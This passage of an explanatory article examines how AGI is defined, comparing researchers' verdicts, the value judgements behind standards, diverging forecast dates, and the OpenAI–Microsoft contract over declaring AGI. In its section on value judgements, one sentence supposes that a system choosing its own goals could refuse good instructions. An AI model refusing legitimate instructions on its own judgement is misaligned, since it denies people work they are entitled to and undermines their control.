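The comparison also addressed what counts as one system. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society notes that abilities spread across several AI systems aren't necessarily Astra's. If they were, the AI industry as a whole might have reached AGI before any single model did.

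There was no accepted test that Huang and Brockman could have used. By some older definitions AI reached AGI several years ago, and by others it still lacks essential abilities, as Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains. The people he interviewed reached different verdicts partly because they cared about different things:

| Researcher | What matters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
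| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks | AGI arrived with large language models |
| Joscha Bach | Learning and reasoning well after much less reading and computing | Not yet |
| Ben Goertzel | Creativity, among other things | Not yet |

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters it can go on to do many other things. In people, language is a separate faculty, so someone who loses it through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. He thinks language models lack this clean separation, so on his account the human division of abilities is a poor guide to how they became general.

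Bach's objection is close to Chollet's, since Bach wants a system that learns better than a person after reading far less. Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. A system that could do whatever an educated person can do would meet the AGI score's standard, but Goertzel, whose book popularised the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

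### Choosing a standard is a value judgement

If people disagree about AGI because they care about different things, more test results won't end the disagreement. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that such disagreement is unavoidable because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone healthy, for example, describes the state of their body and also judges that state to be good. Likewise, calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it, so people with different values will disagree about what counts as intelligent.

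They go through the choices behind well-known definitions:

- **Whose work counts.** OpenAI's charter is about economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people do for their families and friends. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test in which a system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million.
- **Mind or body.** One well-known test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar American kitchen. Many other definitions leave out physical tasks.
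- **One mind or many.** Most tests examine a single system working alone, although people solve many of their hardest problems in groups.
- **Goals.** Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever those are. Someone could instead count the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing.

Whether a system should question its goals matters for safety. A system that never does so will carry out bad instructions, but one that decides its own goals could refuse good instructions. Developers can't use a definition of intelligence to decide which of these to build.

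Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find values even in definitions meant only to give people a common language. In 2023 another DeepMind group proposed levels of AGI for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But the best standard for measuring progress may not be the best for assessing risk, as Astra's cyber rating suggests. Whoever chooses a standard for risk has to decide which risks matter most.

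A shared standard can also shape what it measures. The levels of AGI were modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation. Critics of the driving levels argue that they encouraged people to see full automation as the natural future of transport and left the decision to experts. An AGI score that rises towards 100% could similarly lead people to assume that every system should cover every domain, although a company that translates contracts has little use for musical judgement.

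Some standards are still better than others. Once someone has decided that memory matters, whether a test measures memory or just careful reading is a question of fact. The argument does imply that whoever sets a standard should say what it is for. Hendrycks and colleagues partly do this when they say that their score isn't meant to predict automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want to go further and involve more of the people AI will affect, since experts currently write the standards. It isn't obvious how the public could choose between scoring rules, but people who might lose their jobs could reasonably ask for a measure of how far AI can replace workers, alongside a measure of intelligence.

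### How forecasts change with the definition

Forecasts for AGI can differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events. Two rows of the table show the median dates, as of July 2026, for two questions about AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The other two rows are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events.

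| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | One system passes a short list of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | One system passes a harder list, which includes a longer Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| The institute's superforecasters | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
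| The institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

The first two rows best show the definition's effect, because both groups use the same website and probably overlap. The harder list adds about four years. The difference between 2032 and 2050 is more difficult to interpret. The institute's definition is demanding, since a system that beat top professionals in every office job but one would not qualify. But its forecasters are also different people, who may expect slower progress. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

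The dates are also calculated differently. The institute's are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and would reach 50% only after 2050.

Adam Khoja gives a 50% chance by the end of 2028 to yet another event, an AGI score above 95%. A system could have excellent memory, sight and hearing and still be a worse lawyer than the top 10% of lawyers, so Khoja could be right about 2028 and the institute's experts right about 2050. People who use such dates to plan a career or a law need to know which event each date refers to.

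### When a definition had legal effect

Most of these disputes don't have to be settled, but a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once required someone to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and received rights to its technology, except for AGI. OpenAI's board would determine when the company had reached it.

This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. The charter's definition didn't help much, because lawyers could argue for years about which work is economically valuable and what counts as outperforming people. The two companies reportedly settled on a threshold of $100 billion in profit, which is a strange measure of intelligence but suits a contract because accountants can check it.

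In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms, under which a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel's verdict mattered less than it would have before, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. But OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and the panel would have had to choose between standards that researchers still dispute.

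In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a capped total, regardless of its technological progress. When Brockman said five months later that he thought AGI was here, his remark could no longer affect the payments.
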